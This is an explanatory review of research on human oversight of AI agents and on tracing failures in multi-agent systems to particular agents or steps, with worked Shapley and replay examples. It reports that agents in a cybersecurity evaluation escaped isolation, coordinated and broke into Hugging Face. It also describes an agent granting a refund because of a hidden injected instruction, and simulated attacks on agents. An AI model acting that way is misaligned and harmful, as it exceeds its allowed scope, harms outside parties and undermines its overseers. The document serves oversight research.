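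Much of their other evidence comes from different activities, such as essay writing, or from users' own accounts of losing concentration. This evidence better supports the claim that overseeing agents is difficult than the claim that doing so causes a lasting loss of ability. Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for someone to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that someone has to authorise, and that agents are improving too quickly for people to catch up. That is a reasonable concern, but settling it would require long-term studies of people overseeing agents.

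Proposed remedies include breaks, rotating people between tasks, regular practice without AI, and choosing overseers who don't benefit from approval. Some would also help to measure the problem. Organisations can check whether reviews get shorter as an agent's work gets more complex, or whether overseers reject less and less, though fewer rejections could also mean that the agent has improved.

Planting known errors gives a more direct measure. If an overseer catches 20 of 50 planted errors, the estimated catch rate is 40%, with a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. Planting also makes errors more common, which might help keep the overseer alert. The planted errors have to resemble real ones, though, or the overseer could learn to spot them and still miss the real ones. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance and that employers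 could misuse the data.

### When there is too much to review

Oversight can weaken when there is more to check, even if each overseer stays equally skilled and alert. Software companies have unusually good data on this because they record who reviews each pull request (a proposed set of code changes). *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a company whose technology chief set a goal in June 2025 of using AI to double the number of completed pull requests per engineer. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

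By the end, AI had written about 90% of pull requests, according to the company's own labels. Pull request volume had grown to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers had grown to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as much to handle.

| Share of pull requests | Earlier | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| With a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
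| Reviewed by an AI tool | 19% | 84% |

People were still reviewing more code than before. For every 100 pull requests at the start, there were about 310 at the end. The number that a person reviewed rose from 89 to about 211, and the number with a written comment from 39 to about 65. But the number that no person reviewed also rose, from 11 to about 99.

The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. This fits a fixed capacity for careful review better than a general loss of interest. But an approval without comment doesn't prove that the reviewer was careless, because sound code may need no comment.

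He and colleagues found no sign of a sudden drop in quality. Developers reversed a slightly smaller share of changes than before, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. These measures could miss security flaws, outages and code that becomes hard to maintain. The company may also have applied its AI label more often to safer changes. The AI reviewers may have caught enough errors to make up for the missing human reviews, but the study didn't test their accuracy.

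The change was also partly a management decision, because late in the period the company began sending some pull requests through AI review and automatic approval. Its circumstances were unusually favourable to AI, with no limits on spending for coding tools, so other companies may not see the same change.

The evidence from public projects is more mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined more than 2,000 open-source repositories from AI developers and other organisations. Someone other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of pull requests without signs of AI use, and this rate stayed steady. The rate for AI-written pull requests was typically about eight percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared when the analysis weighted results by contributor. This suggests that the gap came from a few prolific contributors rather than a general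 tendency to accept AI-written code without review. Among a group the paper calls "fleet operators", the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), developers say that the extra load can lead to fatigue and to shallow or skipped reviews, but also that AI helps them review, for example by explaining a change or showing where to focus. Some organisations have dropped human review. The paper quotes the software company StrongDM's instructions to its agents: "Code must not be reviewed by humans."

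### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems it classes as high-risk, such as those used in hiring. According to Mitchell and colleagues' summary of Article 14, overseers must be able to watch for anomalies, interpret the system's outputs, and disregard, override or reverse them. They must also be able to intervene in the system's operation and remain alert to automation bias. The companies that supply and use these systems must make this possible.

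These duties do not apply yet. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists as high-risk, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

The Act addresses adaptation only in part. It mentions automation bias, the risk that people may come to rely on a system too much, but knowing about that risk may not be enough to prevent it. Sánchez describes a trial with 44 doctors who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those who received suggestions containing deliberate errors still reasoned less accurately than those who received unaltered ones. The trial had no untrained group, so it doesn't show whether the course helped.

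Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires developers of systems that keep learning after release to limit the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. Article 14, which covers human oversight, has no matching requirement to test whether the overseer still catches as many errors after a year as on the first day.

Such a requirement would be hard to enforce without an agreed way to measure oversight. Gaube and colleagues note that the legal criteria are already difficult to turn into something an inspector can test. Sánchez proposes that hospitals track how often clinicians override an AI and audit how well they perform without it, but says that both measures still need validation.

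## Which agent or step caused an outcome?

An overseer who learns that a system has failed still has to decide what to fix. If several agents worked on the task, the mistake that caused the failure may have happened long before anything looked wrong. Finding it means tracing the failure to an agent or step within a single run. The models' weights stay fixed during the run, so how training shaped an agent's behavior is a separate question.

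Suppose a writer agent miscopies a sales figure into a report, and a checker agent approves the report without comparing the figure with its source. The report goes out with the wrong figure. Whether the writer, the checker or both caused this error depends on how "cause" is defined.

### But-for causes and Shapley values

An error is a but-for cause of a failure if the failure would not have happened without it. Testing this requires a counterfactual, which describes what would have happened if one thing had been different and its effects had followed. The report would have been right if the writer had copied the figure correctly, and the checker would have caught the mistake if it had looked at the source, so both errors are but-for causes. Both learners in the cursor example are also but-for causes, because either one alone would have converged.

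Suppose two agents each look up one of the numbers in a sum, and both numbers are too high. Correcting just one leaves the total wrong, so neither error is a but-for cause, even though nothing else went wrong.

The Shapley value, named after the same Lloyd Shapley whose game makes fictitious play cycle, divides the whole failure among the errors. Start with no errors and add them one at a time, noting how much each one raises the probability of failure. An error's Shapley value is its average contribution over all possible orders:

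φᵢ = average over all orders of [v(errors before i, plus i) − v(errors before i)]

Here v is the probability of failure when only the listed errors are present. In the writer and checker example, the report fails when the second error is added, whichever it is. In the sum example, the first error added is enough to cause failure. Each error comes first in one of the two orders and second in the other, so each gets ½ in both examples.

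| | Failure needs both errors | Either error is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Result of correcting one error | Success | Failure |
| But-for causes | Both | Neither |
| Shapley value | ½ each | ½ each |

A developer can use the but-for test to find out what fixing a single error would have achieved. It would have prevented the failure in one case but not in the other. The Shapley value divides responsibility among the errors so that the shares add up to the whole failure, but a share of one half doesn't mean that fixing that error would have halved the risk.

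The shares are not always equal. Suppose two writers each copy a figure wrongly and the checker, who would have caught both mistakes, checks neither. The report fails if the checker lapses and at least one figure is wrong. The checker's lapse gets a share of ⅔ and each writer's error gets ⅙. Only the checker's lapse is a but-for cause.

### The Who&When benchmark

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, introduced Who&When, a benchmark of 184 logs of failed runs from 127 systems of language-model agents. An algorithm assembled 126 of these systems, with one log from each. The other 58 logs come from Magentic-One, a hand-designed team of agents. The tasks are questions that often require searching the web or reading files.

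The goal is to find the decisive error, a mistake by a particular agent at a particular step whose correction would turn the failure into a success. If a run has several such mistakes, the earliest is the decisive error. This is the but-for test plus a tie-breaking rule, so in the first example the writer gets all the blame and the checker gets none.

The definition also allows the steps after the correction to adjust "to ensure correctness", which matters when either error alone would cause the failure. If correcting the first number in the sum leads the second agent to get its number right too, the first error is decisive. If the second agent would have made its mistake anyway, neither error is decisive, but the annotators still had to name one.

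Three experts spent a total of 84 hours labelling the logs. They were unsure about 15–30% of their labels and discussed those until they agreed. Zhang and colleagues then had language models look for the mistake in each log by reading it all at once, reading it one step at a time, or repeatedly choosing the half that seemed to contain the mistake. The best method identified the right agent in 53.5% of cases and the right step in 14.2%.

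### Judging from the log

Those figures are now out of date. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to map which steps use information from earlier ones, flag the steps that may have gone wrong, and trace where each error came from and what it affected. The model then picks the step whose correction would most plausibly have made the run succeed.

In one run, the agents had to count the films common to two rankings. At step 12, a browsing agent retrieved a table that included *Demon Slayer*. Another agent left the film out of its comparison at step 16, and at step 19 the system answered five instead of six. DeFA attributes the error to step 16 rather than step 19, as the experts did.

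DeFA identified the right agent in 72.3% of the 184 runs and the exact step in 52.7%. When the same model was given each log all at once and answered directly, it identified the agent in 62.5% and the step in 17.9%. A newer model alone did little better than those of 2025, so most of the improvement in finding the step seems to come from how DeFA organises the search.

Two more methods trace errors through the log. *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents CHIEF, which splits a run into subtasks, has a model write down what each subtask should have achieved, and works backwards from the failure. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) presents EMFA, which also looks for loops in which agents keep repeating themselves without progress. The table includes FAMAS, an older method that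 reruns the task many times and compares the runs statistically.

| Method | Has the correct answer | Hand-crafted system: agent, step | Generated systems: agent, step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | No | 12.0%, 4.2% | 29.1%, 19.1% |
| All at once | No | 48.3%, 5.2% | 59.5%, 15.9% |
| CHIEF | No | 72.4%, 29.3% | 68.8%, 45.6% |
| EMFA | No | 74.1%, 32.8% | 66.7%, 50.0% |
| CHIEF | Yes | 77.6%, 29.3% | 76.8%, 52.0% |
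| FAMAS | Yes | 62.1%, 41.4% | 55.6%, 23.8% |

Some of these differences are tiny. On the hand-crafted system, EMFA found the correct step in only two more of the 58 logs than CHIEF did. Over all 184 logs, EMFA's scores work out at 69.0% for the agent and 44.6% for the step. These are lower than DeFA's scores, but the two methods used different language models.

These scores measure agreement with experts who also judged from the logs and didn't rerun the tasks. A successor, Who&When Pro, avoids relying on such judgments by creating the failures. According to *ReCast* (2026), the benchmark's builders inserted an error into each successful run and kept only the runs that then failed, which gave them 12,326 failed runs. On 300 of these, Deng and colleagues' method found the step 80.3% of the time, compared with 69.7% for reading the whole log at once. The labels may be more reliable, but inserted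 errors may be easier to spot than agents' own errors. The benchmark should also rarely include failures that either of two errors could have caused alone, because each run had succeeded before the insertion.

*DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses failures that no single correction would repair. It extends the term "decisive error" to mean the step whose correction would help most. In one example, agents had to find a character missing from a piece of code. A browsing agent returned incomplete definitions at step 8, a second agent passed them on at step 9, and a third made up an answer from them at step 12, which DCFA identifies as the decisive error.

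To score a step, DCFA corrects every step up to and including it and has a language model predict the final answer. The score is how much closer this prediction is to the right answer than the prediction with one fewer correction. The corrections always run from the start of the log to the end, so the score measures each error's contribution in only one order. In the first example above, the writer would get all the blame, because correcting the writer's error already fixes the report. In the second, whichever agent looked up its number last would get all the blame. The Shapley value avoids this by averaging each error's contribution over all possible orders.

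### When experts name different steps

The experts who labeled the Who&When logs had to agree on one step per log. Kim and colleagues (2026) dropped that requirement in *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*. They hired three experts with five to ten or more years of experience in AI to review 289 logs. The experts independently marked every step they thought had contributed to the failure and explained what the agent should have done instead. The work took about 346 hours.

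Of the steps that at least one expert marked, all three experts marked 16.2%, two marked 27.8%, and only one marked 56.1%. According to In and colleagues, failures often have several plausible causes, depending on what the observer thinks the agents should have done. For example, one analyst may fault an agent for writing code before searching the web, while another considers that a reasonable way to start.

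Some of this disagreement could arise even if every expert reasoned perfectly. When a failure needs two errors, an expert who blames the writer and one who blames the checker have both named a but-for cause. The experts could also mark as many steps as they liked, and nobody told them to look for the earliest decisive error. Their disagreement therefore doesn't directly measure how many Who&When labels are wrong.

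In and colleagues go further and argue that language models seemed bad at attribution only because earlier benchmarks accepted a single answer. They ran each model three times per log and ranked the steps by how many runs identified them as a cause. They compared this ranking with the experts', on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44 on logs from the hand-crafted system and 0.79 on the others, compared with 0.13 and 0.31 for random rankings.

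The models clearly do much better than chance, but this test is easier than naming one exact step, and 0.44 still leaves plenty of room for error. DeFA also roughly tripled step accuracy on the original single-answer labels, which suggests that the benchmark is not the only cause of low scores.

### Replaying the run

The direct way to test a counterfactual is to change a step and rerun the task. In *Who Broke the System?*, Xia, Gao and colleagues (2026) object that the results can be unstable, since changing one step often changes the later prompts, tool results and interactions between agents. In their method, a language model reasons about what a correction would have done without carrying it out. The method then uses three other prompts to review the answer, and the feedback becomes training data for that model. With a 7-billion-parameter model, this raised step accuracy on logs from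 the generated systems from 19.0% to 38.1%. They trained and tested on different parts of Who&When, so these figures aren't comparable with those in the table.

Replay can also be expensive. According to Wang, Wu and colleagues, FAMAS used about 432,000 tokens per log on the hand-crafted system, 20 times as many as reading the log once. (Tokens are the words and word fragments that a model processes.)

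If an outcome varies between replays, a judge who gives a single answer doesn't remove that variation. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) measures it with a tool that keeps everything before a chosen step, has the same model make that step's decision again, and lets the run continue. The tool repeats this many times and counts how often the bad outcome occurs.

One of Shah's examples is a customer-service agent that receives a message with a hidden instruction to issue a refund. Suppose the agent looks up the order at step 1, decides whether to grant the refund at step 2, and carries out the decision at step 3. Suppose also that step 1 has no effect on the decision, and that the agent wrongly grants the refund 30% of the time. In the recorded run, it granted the refund.

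| Step decided afresh | Continuations with a wrongful refund |
|---|---|
| 1. Look up the order | 30% |
| 2. Decide | 30% |
| 3. Issue the refund | 100% |

Redrawing step 1 appears to prevent the refund 70% of the time, but only because step 2 then runs again and can turn out differently. A developer who corrected something harmless at step 1 and reran the task once would have a 70% chance of seeing it succeed, and might conclude that step 1 caused the failure. The same problem could produce wrong labels in Who&When Pro if some runs failed after the insertion for an unrelated reason.

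Shah's remedy is to attribute the outcome to the latest step at which redrawing it still makes a statistically detectable difference, which here is step 2. More continuations make the estimates more precise. If 6 of 20 continuations end in a refund, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is about 15% to 52%, compared with 24% to 37% if 60 of 200 do.

The rule can also become misleading as precision increases. Suppose the refund tool asks for confirmation at step 3 and the agent backs out 2% of the time. Twenty continuations would probably all end in a refund, so the rule would still pick step 2. With 500 continuations, the 2% would probably be detectable, and the rule would pick step 3 instead. It would make sense to also require a minimum effect size.

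Redrawing a decision can also miss a mistake that the agent makes consistently. If the agent grants the refund every time it reads the hidden instruction, redrawing step 2 changes nothing and no step appears to matter, even though refusing at step 2 would have prevented the refund. Shah's tool can also force a particular action or edit what the agent reads, and either would expose such a mistake.

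For failures that involve several steps, the tool estimates Shapley values by sampling different orders. Shah tested this on an artificial system that fails only if two steps both go wrong. His figures imply that each step goes wrong 30% of the time when redrawn. The system then fails 9% of the time if both steps are redrawn, 30% if one keeps its recorded error, and always if both do. The correct Shapley value for each step is therefore

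½ × [(0.30 − 0.09) + (1 − 0.30)] = 0.455

The tool's estimates were 0.44 and 0.45. The exact values add up to 0.91 instead of 1 because the system would fail 9% of the time even if both steps were redrawn. If either error alone were enough to cause the failure, that rate would be 51%, and the same calculation would give 0.245 for each step. So the Shapley value can distinguish cases where both errors are needed from cases where either is enough, when the comparison is with a fresh attempt instead of a correct one.

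These checks are useful because the right answers are known in advance, but Shah reports them only for artificial systems. The method also needs tools that can safely be run again, which rules out a tool that sends real refunds.

### Checking that a replay is faithful

Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that a transcript alone can't establish that an agent failed because of something in its history. To support such a claim, they say, researchers should either restore the agent and its environment to a point partway through the run, change only the suspected part of the history, and let the agent continue, or use a method that others have validated against such experiments.

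A set of simulated attacks on agents illustrates why a route's share of successful attacks can be a misleading measure of vulnerability. About 85% of the successful attacks reached the agent through the response of an online service, but about 85% of the labelled tasks delivered their attacks that way. After adjustment for the type of attack, the data showed no clear difference between routes.

Editing an agent's transcript can also have a different effect from changing the environment it acts in. If an agent deletes a file by mistake, removing the mistake from the transcript won't bring the file back. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite a study in which coding agents fixed 58.9% of a series of bugs when each started from a clean copy of the code, but only 36.5% when they inherited the results of earlier repairs. Editing only the transcript would not have revealed this difference.

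Even a careful replay may not match the original run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved snapshots of 24 states in a test environment whose tools fail at random, then restored each snapshot five times and applied a fixed sequence of actions. The five copies always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 of them when tools failed 20% of the time.

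The snapshots had omitted the current position in the computer's stream of random numbers. All the replays restarted from the same wrong position, so the same events appeared in each of them even though those events hadn't happened in the original run. Comparing the replays only with each other would have missed the fault. Saving and restoring the position removed every difference between the replays and the original.

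The experiment shows that researchers should measure how well a replay matches the original. Pakhomov and Nijkamp found no existing replay method that reports this measurement. The experiment doesn't show that any published attribution is wrong, because the final result was the same in every case and no language model was involved.

How closely a replay must match the original run depends on the question. Estimating how often an agent would make a mistake in a given situation only requires replays with the same probabilities as the original. Finding out whether this particular run would have succeeded also requires reusing the same random events. In the refund example, redrawing step 1 while keeping the random numbers behind step 2 would lead to the same refund, correctly showing that step 1 did not cause it. Shah notes that reusing random events is hard with language models once the replay's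 text differs from the original, and commercial services often return different answers to identical requests.

### The Hugging Face incident

These problems become much harder with hundreds of agents. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

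If such a record is complete, investigators can use it to establish who posted what and in what order. They can find the first message that proposed an idea and see which agents replied. Showing that a particular agent changed the outcome is much harder.

Suppose the 700 agents were interchangeable and the attack needed a certain number of them. Every agent was a but-for cause if the attack needed all 700, but none was if it needed 699 or fewer. Each agent's Shapley value is 1/700 in both cases. We can't tell from the number that took part how many were needed, and real agents probably contributed unequally.

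The roughly 500 agents that did not join could also have mattered, for instance by posting something that others used. The most useful but-for cause may be the failure to keep the agents isolated as intended, rather than any agent. Isolation might have prevented them from coordinating, whereas removing one participant might have changed nothing.

An agent that read a message and then joined may have been persuaded by it, or may have been about to join anyway. Its written reasoning is evidence about which is more likely, but the reason an agent gives may not be what changed its behaviour. A stronger test would restore copies of the agent, in a sealed environment, to the point just before it read the message, and compare what they do with and without it. The other agents' earlier messages would still be fixed, so the test would measure only that agent's response and not how the rest of the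 group would have reacted.

Suppose 60% of the copies that read the message joined, compared with 40% of those that didn't read it. If the message never discouraged an agent from joining, then a third of the copies that joined after reading it did so because of it. Running more copies would give a more precise estimate of that fraction, but it wouldn't reveal whether the original agent joined because of the message.

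## Can a behaviour be traced through a history of mutual training?

The methods for tracing a failed run assume that the models don't change during the run. A habit a model picked up in training is harder to trace, because each experience changed what the model did next and therefore what it could learn later. If other components were learning from its behaviour, the experience changed their data too. In a proposer-solver loop, skipping one of the solver's updates would change its answers, which would change the proposer's rewards and then the questions it writes.

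Suppose a learner tries one of two options in each of three rounds. Option A works 60% of the time and option B 80%, but the learner isn't given these rates. It estimates each option's success rate from its own results, using 50% for an untried option, and picks the option with the higher estimate, or A if they tie. In the recorded run, it tries A and fails, then tries B twice and succeeds both times, so it then prefers B.

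The first failure changed what the learner chose next. Without it, the learner would have chosen A again in the second round. If A had then worked, the learner would have stayed with A and never tried B. Deleting the failure and replaying the other two observations doesn't reveal this effect, because the learner still prefers B.

The table averages over everything that could have followed the first failure.

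| First failure | Later data | Chance of ending with B | Success rate of the final choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | As they arise | 80% | 76.0% |
| Deleted | Replayed from the original runs | 64% | 72.8% |
| Deleted | Collected afresh | 32% | 66.4% |

The failure made the learner better by 9.6 percentage points, mostly by pushing it towards B early. Replay finds only 3.2 of them.

### The influence of one experience

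*Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (Rege, 2026) defines the influence of a single occurrence, meaning one experience at one moment in training. The definition keeps everything up to and including that moment as it happened, changes only the weight of the learner's update on the experience, and lets the learner collect the rest of its data afresh. A weight of 1 gives the ordinary update, and a weight of 0 means the learner saw the outcome but learned nothing from it. The influence is the rate at which the expected final result changes as the weight moves away from 1.

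Rege proves that this quantity has two parts:

influence = average influence under replay + sum over possible futures of (change in the future's probability × its final result)

Most attribution methods were designed for fixed datasets, where the second part is zero because the learner can't affect later data. In the three-round example, the second part accounts for the missing 6.4 points.

Replay can even get the direction of an effect wrong. Suppose a learner with a ¼ chance of picking option 1 picks it and gets a reward, which raises that chance to ½. Option 1 always gives a reward, option 2 gives one 95% of the time, and the learner makes one more, much larger update (a learning rate of 1.5). In Rege's formulas, giving the first reward slightly more weight lowers the final probability of option 1 at a rate of about 0.02 under replay, but raises it at a rate of about 0.23 if the learner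 chooses again. The update rule divides each reward by the probability of the choice that earned it, so another reward from option 1 produces a smaller update when the learner already favours that option. Replay includes this smaller update but leaves out the learner's greater chance of choosing option 1.

Rege explains the reversal by saying that a zero reward drives the learner away from a bad option. This is a sensible explanation of why failures can help, as in the three-round example, but it doesn't fit the model in the proof, where a zero reward leaves the learner unchanged.

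More replaying wouldn't solve the problem, even for an investigator who knew how likely every possible future was and what replaying each one would give. In Rege's counterexample, the final result depends on a coin that lands heads half the time after the ordinary update. If the update is slightly stronger, heads becomes more likely in one environment and less likely in another. The influence is therefore positive in one environment and negative in the other, even though both produce identical records and replays. To tell the two apart, the investigator would have to change the learner and watch how the environment responds, much as Gao and colleagues deployed altered models to measure how sensitive the data were to the changes.

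### When logs are enough

Logged data are enough if the learner affects its future data only through its actions, and the investigator knows both the update rule and the probability of each action. The investigator can then reweight the recorded runs to estimate what would have happened with an altered learner. If the original learner had a 50% chance of taking an action and the altered learner would have had a 25% chance, a run containing that action counts half as much. Over several rounds, the investigator multiplies the ratios from each round.

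Every action the altered learner might take must have had some chance of appearing in the original data. The three-round learner fails this condition because it always chooses B after the first failure, so there is no record of what A would have done in the second round. Some random exploration would fix that.

This method can still apply when the learner's partner is also learning. Rege's condition allows the environment to depend on the recorded history, so it covers a partner that learns only from recorded actions, but not one that also reads the learner's unrecorded reasoning.

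However, the theorem applies to the full distribution of runs, and a developer usually has only one run. Estimating the distribution takes many runs that share the same history up to the occurrence. The weights can also become extreme. If the altered learner is 5% more likely to take each of 100 recorded actions, that run counts about 130 times as much as before.

Replay becomes more accurate when learning is slow. For a two-option learner whose choice probabilities stay away from 0 and 1, Rege proves a bound on the error that shrinks with the square of the learning rate. But the bound also grows with roughly the square of the number of remaining rounds, so it guarantees little for an experience early in a long run. A compromise is to let the altered learner collect new data for a few rounds and use the original data distribution after that. Rege presents no experiments, so the size of these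 errors when training real language models is unknown.

### A model that learns from its own text

In *Self-Generated Feedback Destabilizes Test-Time Training*, Luo, Li and Ghanem (2026) ran the kind of intervention Rege's theory calls for. They studied language models that keep updating some of their weights while in use. Each model read about 8,000 tokens of a book, then wrote 105 chunks of 1,024 tokens and took a learning step after each one. At intervals the researchers tested it on later passages from the same book and restored its previous state afterward, so that the test couldn't affect what followed. A control model also wrote and read its own text but discarded the updates.

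Keeping the updates made the smallest model, labelled 125M, worse by 3.01 nats, so it typically gave the actual next token about a twentieth of the probability it would otherwise have given. The 760M model got worse by 6.00 nats and the 3B model by 0.40. Updating on real text improved predictions, so updating wasn't harmful in itself.

Luo and colleagues changed one link of the loop at a time to find out where the damage came from. The table gives the results for the 125M model.

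| Who writes the text | Does the tested model keep its updates? | Added error (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| The tested model, as it learns (the full loop) | Yes | 3.01 |
| A frozen copy | Yes | 0.052 |
| Another model's full loop, recorded | No | 1.606 |
| Another model's full loop, recorded | Yes | 3.874 |

When a frozen copy wrote the text, the learner still trained on generated text, but its updates could no longer change the text it would learn from next. This removed 98.3% of the damage, and 98.8% in the 760M model. The learner's weights moved further from their starting values than in the full loop, so the size of the weight change doesn't explain the damage either.

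A frozen writer never produces badly degraded text, so this comparison can't show how such text affects a model. To test that, the researchers gave recorded degraded text to models that had adapted to different books. Having the text in context added 1.606 nats, and learning from it added another 2.268. In the 3B model, learning from the recording added 0.193 nats.

These figures are not shares of the blame, because they don't divide a single total. The recorded text did 3.874 nats of damage to its readers, more than the 3.01 in the main experiment. Freezing the writer removes 98% of the damage, and discarding the updates removes all of it by the definition of the control, so the two shares would add up to 198%. Both links are but-for causes, like the writer's and checker's errors in the last section. A Shapley calculation would give each about half, mostly because neither does much harm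 without the other. Luo and colleagues therefore describe their work as locating the path to the damage, and the frozen-writer result is strong evidence that the path runs through the learner's influence on its own future text.

They also tested single updates by copying the model just before a chunk, letting both copies process the chunk, and keeping the update in only one. This comparison is close to Rege's definition, but it measures only the short-term effect. In the full loop, keeping an update improved prediction of the chunk it came from by 0.035 nats and worsened prediction of the next real passage by 0.038 nats. This worsening grew from 0.006 nats early in the stream to 0.113 nats late in the stream.

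The damage was more uneven than these averages suggest. In a related test on longer passages of recorded text, learning from the last passages did an average of 0.75 nats of damage, but the median was only 0.006. Twelve of the 72 measurements exceeded 0.5 nats, and all twelve came from four of the 24 recorded sequences. So an investigator could trace much of the late damage to a few sequences, but couldn't assume that a given late update was harmful.

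The main comparisons used six books. The effect depends on the size of the updates. With a standard training method on a different model, Qwen3-4B, the loop added 1.23 nats of damage at one learning rate and caused no clear damage at a tenth of that rate.

The proposed remedy, Settlement, keeps an update only if it doesn't make the model worse at predicting independent real text. This almost eliminated the damage, mainly by rejecting nearly every update. In the 125M model, it accepted 22 of 936 updates based on generated text. On a stream of real text it accepted 89 of 113, so it did distinguish useful updates from harmful ones.

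### Credit that steers learning

Settlement uses an estimate of each update's effect to determine what the model learns. Credit assignment similarly turns a team's result into a training signal for each member during joint training, so a mistaken attribution changes the team's later behaviour.

*Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs* (Ben-Gal and Tong, 2026) considers teams in which every agent writes an answer and a router picks one to submit. Only the submitted answer receives a reward. Every agent learns from that reward under shared reward, while only the agent whose answer was picked learns from it under winner-take-all. An agent's marginal contribution is the difference between the team's reward and what the team would have earned without that agent.

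Suppose agent 2 is right 90% of the time, and agent 1 can write in either a plain or a confident style. The confident style makes agent 1 less accurate but more likely to be picked.

| Agent 1's style | Accuracy | Picked | Team's expected reward | Winner-take-all pay | Marginal contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 70% | 50% | 0.80 | 0.35 | −0.10 |
| Confident | 60% | 80% | 0.66 | 0.48 | −0.24 |

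Winner-take-all trains agent 1 to be confident, which lowers the team's total reward by 0.14. Agent 1's reward rises by 0.13, but agent 2's falls by 0.27, from 0.45 to 0.18.

The proof that winner-take-all is biased uses the same accounting. Under this rule, the agents' expected rewards add up to the team's expected reward. Each agent follows the gradient of its own expected reward instead of the team's, which leaves out its effect on the other agents' expected rewards. That effect is zero if the router's choice doesn't depend on what the answers contain, because an agent then can't take selections from the others by changing its answer.

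Marginal contribution favours the plain style by 0.14, as does the team's shared reward. Agent 2's solo reward doesn't depend on agent 1's answer, so subtracting it shifts agent 1's signal by the same amount for both styles. Shared reward therefore also points in the right direction on average. The advantage of marginal contribution is that it can be less noisy, because under shared reward an agent's updates also reflect the other agents' luck.

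Ben-Gal and Tong prove that the noise of such a signal has three sources. The first remains no matter what is subtracted, the second depends on how well the subtracted amount was chosen, and the third comes from having to estimate the signal. The third can add more noise than the subtraction removes, as they found with teams of three language models solving school mathematics problems. The table gives the average squared size of an update, relative to shared reward.

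| Training signal | After 25 updates | After 150 updates |
|---|---|---|
| Winner-take-all | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| Exact contribution, with every answer graded | 0.26 | 0.48 |
| Contribution estimated from submitted answers | 1.90 | 15.4 |
| Hybrid | 0.66 | 0.80 |

The estimate of an agent's contribution includes a correction that is divided by the probability that the router picked the graded answer. If that probability is 1%, the correction is multiplied by 100, and such small probabilities become common once the router is confident. The hybrid avoids this division, so it is less noisy, but it no longer gives an unbiased measure of the agent's contribution. The best training signal therefore isn't necessarily the best one for explaining what an agent did.

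Less noise did not help the three-agent teams learn. Accuracy rose by 3.3 points with the hybrid and 4.6 with shared reward, too small a difference to show that either was better. With nine agents, shared reward depends more on other agents' luck. In that experiment, agents trained on estimated contributions beat those trained on shared reward in 24 of 30 comparisons and tolerated twice the learning rate, which supports the argument about noise. They also beat agents trained with winner-take-all in 21 of 30 comparisons, but that isn't clear evidence of an advantage. The experiment doesn't test the argument about bias, because its router picked agents at random, which keeps the division of work under control but also removes the bias of winner-take-all.

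One fixed number per agent provably can't account for the performance of every possible group unless the agents never interact. In Grislain and colleagues' robot, for example, the effect of retraining the planner depended on the controller.

### Removing an agent or replacing its message

In *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Collaboration*, Li, Tian and colleagues (2026) apply marginal contribution to a pair of models, a Thinker that writes out reasoning and a Solver that uses it to answer. The Thinker's credit is the pair's reward minus the reward the Solver gets alone. They argue that shared reward encourages free-riding, because a useless Thinker still gets full credit whenever the Solver succeeds. But their theorem shows that, under ideal conditions, subtracting the Solver's solo reward doesn't change the average direction of learning, so the undeserved rewards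 are noise that would average out.

With one training method, assigning credit this way scored 1.0 to 2.2 points higher than shared reward on MATH500 for all four models tested. Results elsewhere were mixed. On the AMC23 benchmark, scores rose by 10 to 15 points for three models and fell by 12.5 for the fourth. Assigning credit this way also used extra computation, which Li and colleagues did not give to the shared-reward runs.

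Removing an agent measures the value of its presence. *The Trace Is the State* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) instead estimates the value of a single message. Its method, C3, returns to the point where an agent wrote the message, has the agent write several alternatives, and runs the rest of the team from each one. A message's credit is its average reward minus the average reward for the other alternatives. C3 uses the results for training, while Shah's replay tool resamples decisions in a similar way to explain failures.

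The credit is correct on average if the record contains everything that affects what happens next, including tool results, memory and routing decisions. Random events can be drawn again, but this adds noise. With four continuations per alternative, C3's rankings had a correlation of 0.69 with a reference based on 16 new continuations, compared with 0.29 for a model trained to predict the same values. Two such references had a correlation of 0.73 with each other.

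A two-agent team trained with C3 scored 82.8% on MATH500, compared with 74.5% for a team trained with a shared score and 69.3% for one trained with a learned prediction of value. Those tests limited each answer to 512 tokens. With a limit of 2,048 tokens and different benchmarks, C3 improved on the starting model by an average of 2.3 points, compared with 1.2 for the learned prediction, but this comparison used only one trained model per method.

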